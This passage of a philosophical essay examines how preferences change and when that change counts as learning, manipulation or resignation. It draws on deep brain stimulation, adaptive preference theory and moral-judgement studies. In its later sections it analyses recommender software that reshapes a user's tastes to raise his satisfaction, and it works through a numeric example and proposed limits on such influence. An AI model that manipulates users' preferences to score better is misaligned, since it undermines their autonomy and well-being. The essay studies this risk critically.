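A person can also choose a manic state while well. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Electrodes implanted three years earlier stimulated a small area deep in his brain to help him move, but the stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting gave him both movement and a normal mood.

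He could therefore live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and largely look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide when the stimulation was off, and asked him then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital in accordance with his wishes. (This was an extreme outcome. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, notes that the evidence on psychiatric side effects is mixed, and that large studies at experienced centres have tended to find milder ones.)

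Kraemer suggested in 2013 that the patient might have chosen stimulation because he felt more authentic in that state, but the patient may just have wanted to walk. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls Kraemer's suggestion speculative because it doesn't rest on anything the patient said.

Whatever his reason, he endorsed the change beforehand, while he was competent and after he had lived in both states. But he endorsed it as part of a package, as Nadia did when she accepted the drug in return for a school. He didn't have to think his manic spending was wise, and by agreeing to live on a locked or supervised ward he accepted that other people would limit how far he could act on such desires. He could reasonably want a life that included distorted desires if the alternative was never leaving his bed.

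Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later discussed the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. They argue that a treatment isn't wrong in itself because it changes how a person understands himself, since divorce and bereavement do that too. They think it matters whether he finds the change disruptive or liberating. That may be a good question to ask someone who has been bereaved, but a manic man is likely to find almost any change liberating. The patient's doctors avoided this problem by asking him with the stimulation off, when he could take account of what life would be like with and without it.

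## What separates learning from manipulation and resignation?

The Parkinson's patient chose the stimulation knowing what it would do to him. Most people never choose what changes them, and the landlord didn't choose the flood that led him to care about his tenants. If the landlord's change was an improvement and Arneson's would not be, the difference may lie in how each change comes about.

A more ordinary case makes the possible tests easier to compare. Karim subscribes to a video service. In January he likes long documentaries but gives up on many of the ones it recommends. The service's software selects whatever it predicts will satisfy him most over the year, and it starts showing him short clips of people narrowly avoiding accidents. The clips bore him at first, but by June he loves them and finds documentaries slow. He is now much easier to please, and glad of it. Nobody has lied to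 him. He may have learned to enjoy something new, the service may have manipulated him, or he may have settled for what it offered.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to raise a problem for utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's preferences. They would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster called preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If people's wants always adjusted completely, every policy would satisfy them, so we couldn't use those wants to choose between policies.

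The same problem arises for Karim's video service. If it stopped offering documentaries and he then lost interest in them, the fact that he never watches them would not justify the decision.

The fox is an easy case in one respect, because he has a false belief about the grapes. An informed-desire theory can correct for this by appealing to what he would want if he knew how they tasted. The case is harder for the theory if the fox knows that the grapes are sweet but has lost his taste for sweet things because he never gets any.

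Adjusting to what one can get is often sensible. Suppose a runner ruins her knee and sets out to become a keen swimmer. Elster called this character planning and thought there was nothing wrong with it. But her preferences changed because of a limit on her options, just as the fox's did. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations of the difference in Elster's book and rejects them all:

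- Elster describes adaptation as a purely causal process, unlike deliberate planning. But planning has causes and effects too, unless planners somehow escape the laws of nature.
- Adaptation happens behind a person's back, whereas planning is conscious. But people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks that this makes their desire for dinner or bed less their own.
- Drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order desires guide planning. But second-order desires can themselves be the problem. Marilyn Friedman described a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be free of such disobedient desires. If this leads her, without noticing, to stop minding the dishes, a second-order desire has shaped her preference, but she seems less independent than before.

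Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, which means the explanation of a person's preference has to stay hidden from her. The fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour while admitting that he thinks so only because they are out of reach, but the runner can openly say that she took up swimming because of her knee. This account also rightly excludes hunger, since people who learn what causes hunger still want dinner.

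This test depends on what would happen if someone explained to Karim how the software had trained his tastes. If the clips then lost their charm, Colburn could call the influence covert. But Karim might keep watching, as people often keep liking something after they learn how advertisers got them to like it. In that case the influence would pass the test, because it didn't need to be hidden to work. Parfit's addict also knows exactly why she wants her morning injection, and she still wants it. Colburn is explaining what is wrong with adaptive preferences, and other kinds of influence may be wrong for other reasons, so passing his test doesn't show that nothing was wrong with the change.

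Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argued that character planning leaves a person with a coherent preference structure and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the idea, the fox changes his mind about one bunch of grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes good. The runner changes her reasons as well as her preference, because she comes to care about what swimming offers. The fox could satisfy the VNM axioms with the grapes at the bottom of his ranking, so coherence in this sense requires more than satisfying those axioms.

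Colburn sets this proposal aside, agreeing with another critic that it overlooks some important kinds of adaptation. Deep enough resignation seems to be one of them. In March, Karim might still think that a good film should teach him something and feel that the clips fall short. By June he may have dropped that standard too, so that his preferences fit his reasons again.

### Contentment and deprivation

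The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. If we measure their welfare by how satisfied they are, we will underestimate how badly off they are. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were probably no healthier than the widowers, but they may have expected less.

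The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as something that could change.

The programme gave the women new information, including that other people lived differently and that the authorities could do something about the water. Under an informed-desire theory, their later preferences can therefore take precedence. But Sen's problem can arise even without ignorance. A woman may know that others have more and still want no more for herself, because wanting it would only make her miserable.

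Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Everyone's options are limited, and someone who kept longing for everything out of reach would have a wretched life. He proposed that an adaptive preference is in order if the person endorses it on reflection. The runner's preference passes this test, and perhaps so does that of a villager who has thought about moving to the city and prefers to stay. Bruckner admitted that not just any reflection will do, since someone might endorse his own intransitive preferences on reflection. Requiring full information would be too demanding. His test therefore needs an account of good reflection, and choosing one raises the same difficulties as choosing a procedure for idealising desires.

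Serene Khader argued in 2011 that outsiders often mistake a compromise forced by poor options for a resigned preference. Suppose a woman always serves her husband first and eats what is left. She may have come to believe that she deserves less. But she may also want more food and have decided that she can't risk losing his goodwill. In that case, she would eat more if she had money of her own, and no one would need to change her preferences. The mistake is common because she behaves the same way in both cases, and it can lead well-meaning people to correct a woman's desires when they ought to improve her options.

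Khader limited her concern to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. We can check the last condition, at least in principle. If the service brought back a good choice of documentaries and Karim returned to them within a week, he had only been putting up with the clips. If he ignored them, his tastes had changed. But that wouldn't show that they had changed for the better, because tastes produced by thorough enough manipulation would also persist when the old options returned.

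### Would the person have objected to the process?

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on how it developed without interference or self-deception.

This test is more discriminating than prior or later endorsement because it concerns the process instead of the result. The landlord would have refused a pill, but it is much less clear that he would object to being affected by what he saw and heard while living in one of his own flats. People are usually willing to let such experience influence them even if they can't predict where it will lead. Arneson would object both to how the pill works and to its results. The landlord's change might therefore pass the test while Arneson's fails, a distinction that neither kind of endorsement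 could make.

However, the person who judges the process may be a product of it. If Friedman's obedient wife looks back on her upbringing, she may find nothing wrong with it, because it taught her that wives should be obedient. Christman can reply that the upbringing interfered with her ability to reflect, which is plausible if her parents punished her for asking questions. But suppose they let her ask anything and answered patiently and persuasively. She can then reflect as well as most people, and she still reaches the conclusions they taught her. Every upbringing shapes the standards a child later uses to judge it, so one can't solve the problem by looking for a judge whom nobody has influenced.

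Asking the person as she was before the process began avoids this difficulty but creates another. In January, Karim would probably object to having his tastes trained to suit the software, though by June he might find the whole thing funny. One reason to trust his January judgment is that the clips had not yet influenced it. But the man who lost his prejudice through friendships might have objected at eighteen to making any such friends. If we let his earlier self judge the process, the verdict will depend on the prejudice that the friendships removed.

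Christman's test seems to work best when the earlier and later selves agree about the process, even if they disagree about its result. For example, someone who changes her mind about religion after years of open argument may approve of open argument both before and after the change. When the two selves disagree about the process as well, the test doesn't help us decide which of them is right about it.

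### What if some things are good for people anyway?

The women in Andhra Pradesh seem badly off however they came to be content, so perhaps we should look at what people end up with. Nussbaum lists capabilities that everyone should have, including good health, an education, friendships, play and some control over one's surroundings. A preference is suspect if it leads someone to accept life without one of them. Arneson, too, thinks that some things make a life go better whatever the person wants. On his view, love and philosophy are better for him than mindless work and television, regardless of whether he would approve of the pill or whether it acts in secret.

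Such a standard can still take account of what people want. Nussbaum lists things people should be able to do or have but may decline, so the list doesn't force everyone into the same life. A monk who fasts and a woman who starves may eat equally little, but the monk could eat more if he wanted to.

Objective standards give the clearest answers when someone's situation is desperate. They are less helpful about Karim, who has enough to eat and plenty of play in his evenings. A critic could say that documentaries exercise his mind and the clips don't, but reasonable people disagree about how much that matters at the end of a working day. In St. Jules's version of the pill, which gives Arneson a passion for reading about science, a list of goods might not settle the matter either.

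A subjectivist would have to give up a great deal to use this test. If health is good for a woman whatever she would want, her idealised desires are at most evidence that it is. There would be little point in arguing about how to idealise them, except to find out which procedure gives the most reliable evidence.

She could use the list more cautiously, as a reason to look again at certain preferences. If someone accepts going hungry, that is a reason to find out what they would want if they had more food, more money and less to fear, not proof that they are mistaken. Their answer under those conditions would settle what is good for them. Khader's conditions could work this way. But the subjectivist still has to say which conditions count as better, and it is hard to explain why being well fed is a better condition for judging than being hungry without assuming that being well fed is good.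 She might argue that hunger makes it hard to think about anything else. That covers severe hunger, but it doesn't explain why we should distrust the preferences of someone who is adequately fed but used to having no say.

### Which reasons move a person

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that everyone has the same unchanging fundamental preferences, and that apparent changes in taste are changes in what people know or in how hard it is to get what they want. On their account, a heroin addict has always wanted euphoria, but using the drug makes it harder for him to produce. If they are right, Karim has always wanted entertainment and now gets it more easily, so becoming easier to please was a pure gain. But the theory has to assume that people want things such as euphoria for their own sake, and these assumptions can be as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. Heroin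 also acts on the brain, and it would be surprising if it never altered anyone's fundamental preferences.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a model in which preferences change because different reasons become motivating. Each option has certain properties, and only some of them motivate the person at any time. She has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, called a weighing relation. Between two options, she prefers the one whose currently motivating properties form the higher-ranked set.

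Suppose that repairing the flats keeps the landlord's tenants healthy, and that leaving the flats damp saves him money. Suppose also that his weighing relation ranks healthy tenants above saving money, and saving money above getting neither.

| What moves the landlord | What he sees in repairing | What he sees in not repairing | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only money | nothing | saves money | not repairing |
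| Only his tenants' health | healthy tenants | nothing | repairing |
| Both | healthy tenants | saves money | repairing |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | indifferent |

Before the flood, only money moves the landlord. After a winter in the damp, his tenants' health moves him too, and his preference reverses. He has learned no new facts, and his weighing relation hasn't changed. This account fits his change rather well, because he knew all along that the children were ill, but it hadn't moved him.

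If the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, as Dietrich and List came to accept, the preference that changes is a derived one. The model also can't explain a change in the weighing relation. If a spiteful landlord counted his tenants' health against an option and saving money in its favour, no change in which of these considerations moved him could make him prefer repairs.

The model also gives us no way to judge whether a change is good. If the landlord later moved to a pleasant suburb and stopped caring about his tenants' health, his preferences would return to those in the first row of the table. Even if he is better placed to choose when more of the relevant reasons motivate him, someone has to decide which properties are relevant. Karim now responds to one more property than he used to, the excitement of a near miss, and it would be odd to count that in itself as progress.

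### When an experience outweighs a commitment

Another model is meant to explain why the same experience changes one person and not another. Doyle and Paris are medical students with equally strong preferences for medicine over physics. A patient's death affects them equally, and neither learns anything new from it, but Doyle switches to physics and Paris carries on with medicine. On this model, Paris was more committed to her preference. Commitment measures how hard a preference is to change, which is different from how strong it is. A fickle lover's desire may be intense but gone within days, while most people's slight preference for $1,010 over $1,000 would survive almost anything.

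On this model, an experience suggests a new preference and has a certain intensity. If the person's preferences change, they change to the rational ordering that fits the suggestion and overturns the smallest total of commitments. They change only if

intensity of the experience > total commitment to the preferences it would overturn.

The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine and has an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8, so only Doyle's preference changes.

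In this model, one preference can make another harder to change. Suppose Doyle also had biology in mind, and ranked it between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 3 to medicine over biology and 2 to biology over physics. If he put physics above medicine and changed nothing else, his preferences would be circular. The smallest change that avoids this is to put physics above biology as well, which overturns commitments of 6 + 2 = 8 in total. An experience with an intensity of 7 is no longer enough, so he stays in medicine. Someone who insists on transitive preferences may therefore be harder to change than someone who doesn't.

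The model can be read as advice as well as description. It is reasonable to resist small shocks, since someone who changed careers after every minor setback would never finish a degree. But intensity is a poor guide to whether a change is an improvement, since a beating may be more intense than a good argument. If a bigot were deeply committed to his prejudice, the model would imply that he should keep it unless something very dramatic happened. The model also depends on comparing the intensity of an experience with the firmness of a commitment on a single scale, and nobody has shown how to measure the two independently.

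Karim's case is a problem for the model even as a description. No single clip was intense enough to overturn his preference. If his commitment to documentaries was 4 and each clip had an intensity of 0.1, the model implies that even a thousand clips would leave his preference unchanged. To explain the change, we would have to assume that repeated small experiences weaken commitments, and the model leaves open what strengthens or weakens them. Yet preferences probably change most often through repeated small experiences, and this kind of change is easy to exploit.

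Some models deliberately ignore where a new preference comes from. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, imagine a streaming service that believes a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says he prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. Two new rankings fit this preference while keeping as much as possible of the old ranking. One moves the comedy to the top, and the other moves the arthouse film to the bottom. Haret and Wallner show how to choose between them by asking which of the old comparisons the user would be more reluctant to give up. They accept the new preference as given, so their method would treat it the same way whether he had formed it by watching both films carefully or the service had spent months encouraging it.

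### Whose satisfaction should a recommender count?

Anyone who designs software to satisfy people's preferences has to decide what to do when the software also changes those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that online services have such effects. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering what appeared in people's feeds slightly changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These results don't show that anyone's fundamental preferences changed, but they make it plausible that a service could change them.

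To see why software might do this without anyone intending it, suppose a month of documentaries is worth 6 to Karim in January and a month of clips is worth 2. One month of clips is enough to change his tastes. After that, clips are worth 9 a month to him and documentaries 2. If he keeps watching documentaries, his tastes stay as they are. Over six months, the totals depend on which tastes we use:

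| Tastes used to judge | Six months of documentaries | Six months of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has in January | 36 | 12 |
| Those he has at the time | 36 | 47 |
| Those he has in June after watching clips | 12 | 54 |

Software that maximises Karim's satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will choose the clips, because one dull month leads to five very enjoyable ones. It behaves like an agent that judges each day by what it will value that day, except that the changing tastes are Karim's, not its own.

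In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared existing ways of training AI systems by whether they serve a person's earlier or later preferences. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll's group found that every method favours some moments over others. Systems that learn from people's initial behaviour favour earlier preferences, those that learn from ratings after an interaction favour later ones, and recommenders usually favour engagement in the moment. Designers therefore favour preferences from a particular time when they choose a method, even if they don't intend to.

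One remedy is to make the software short-sighted. If it looked only one month ahead, it would choose documentaries, which would be worth 6 to Karim that month, over clips, which would be worth 2. It would then have no incentive to change his tastes, but he would lose 11 points of satisfaction, measured by the tastes he would have had at the time. Short-sightedness also wouldn't prevent his tastes from changing as a side effect. If the clips had been worth 7 to him in the first month, the software would have shown them anyway, and his tastes would have changed.

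Carroll and colleagues also considered a stricter rule, which allows a system to do something only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. If doing nothing leaves Karim with his documentaries, the rule forbids the clips, because they are worse by his January tastes. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran point out that in practice the rule would often recommend it. Because a single set of preferences is enough to block an action, the rule would forbid music lessons for a child who would rather be outside, and it would have kept the landlord out of his own flat.

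### A changed answer is not always a changed mind

All of this assumes that we can tell when someone's preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's moral judgements are over a few days. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a different order and layout so that participants would not recognise them.

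Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed all the attention checks. On average they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were more common when each patient had several things in their favour, and among people who considered more of the eight features.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models for the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They then divided the participants by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. Of these, 147 were stable in both respects and 153 were unstable in both. When they trained an AI model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable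 group.

Some of the instability is surely carelessness or indecision, since the same pair appeared twice within a single session. But some of it might be moral learning. The more stable participants tended to rely increasingly on the one feature they thought most important. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a short cut. A system that serves people ought to follow the change if they were learning and ignore it if they were tired, but as Keswani and colleagues stress, we can't tell which was happening from a record of choices.

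The study covered at most two weeks, surveyed the general public about hypothetical patients, and kept fewer than a third of the people who started, so it falls far short of showing how moral views develop. But the difficulty it identifies affects every test of how a preference arose. Karim's service has a complete record of what he watched but not of why he watched it, so anyone applying Christman's test or Colburn's would have to ask him.

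### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose five limits on how the systems may do so. They distinguish several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. One of their examples is a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and gradually shortens its users' attention spans, so their limits should apply to Karim.

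One limit, called inner coherence, requires that a system not create too much conflict between the layers over time. It is unrelated to the VNM axioms. While Karim still thinks of himself as someone who likes to learn about the world, his growing taste for clips conflicts with that, and the conflict counts against the service. But the conflict ends if his idea of himself changes too. Since the limit applies to the total conflict over the whole period, a service could even reduce that total by changing him quickly and completely.

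Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with how things went. Karim is delighted, so the service passes. Kanwal and Tran judge by his preferences at the end of the period, so their requirement has the usual weakness of relying on later endorsement, which a successful brainwasher can also obtain.

Kanwal and Tran's limit on the amount of influence is more useful here. It compares how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some alternative, and restricts both the total difference and how fast it may grow. Suppose Karim's liking for documentaries would have fallen from 6 to 5 if he had picked his own videos from a plain list, but falls to 2 with the recommender. The recommender is then responsible for three of the four points lost. The limit would catch a rapid change that nobody noticed, but it would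 restrict an inspiring teacher just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. That seems reasonable, but whoever chooses the comparison largely decides what counts as too much influence.

The limit they call epistemic integrity applies to the beliefs behind a person's preferences. For each of these beliefs, a system must not be expected to increase the error:

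expected error tomorrow ≤ error today.

This limit covers only factual errors, and Kanwal and Tran warn against applying it where the evidence is poor. It is the clearest of their limits and the easiest to defend, because even someone who rejects every list of objective goods can agree that people should not come to want things because their beliefs have become less accurate. It would forbid a system from persuading the fox that the grapes were sour. It would also apply to Karim if the clips made him afraid to travel by convincing him that deadly accidents happen all the time.

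But if he has picked up no false beliefs, the service passes. His preferences changed because he got used to something, and a person can get used to almost anything without making a factual mistake. The rule also doesn't require the service to teach him anything. He now learns much less about the world than he did in January, and since his errors haven't grown, that is allowed. (Kanwal and Tran say that a system may help to reduce errors where it has reliable evidence, but they don't insist on it.)

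Their last proposal, which they don't state as a formula, is that a system that is unsure what a person really wants should protect his ability to shape his own future. This comes closest to explaining what is troubling about Karim's case. He can go back to documentaries whenever he likes if he merely prefers clips, but if he can no longer concentrate for an hour, he has lost something he would need to change his mind, and becoming easier to please has made him more dependent on the service that supplies what pleases him. The landlord's winter in the damp had no such effect, since he could still see the case for saving money. However, some good changes also close off options. For example, a woman who falls in love may become unable to contemplate a life she would once have happily led.

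Kanwal and Tran don't claim these are the only correct limits. They acknowledge that some people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that leaving such preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. Deciding when it does requires a view about which changes are improvements, and they leave others to supply that view.

Karim could give up the service for a month, as the people in the Facebook experiment did, and keep a shelf of documentaries at home. If he was enjoying them again by the end, he could compare both kinds of evening from experience and decide which he wanted more of. He might still choose the clips, but he would have the documentaries available and some idea of how he had come to stop watching them.
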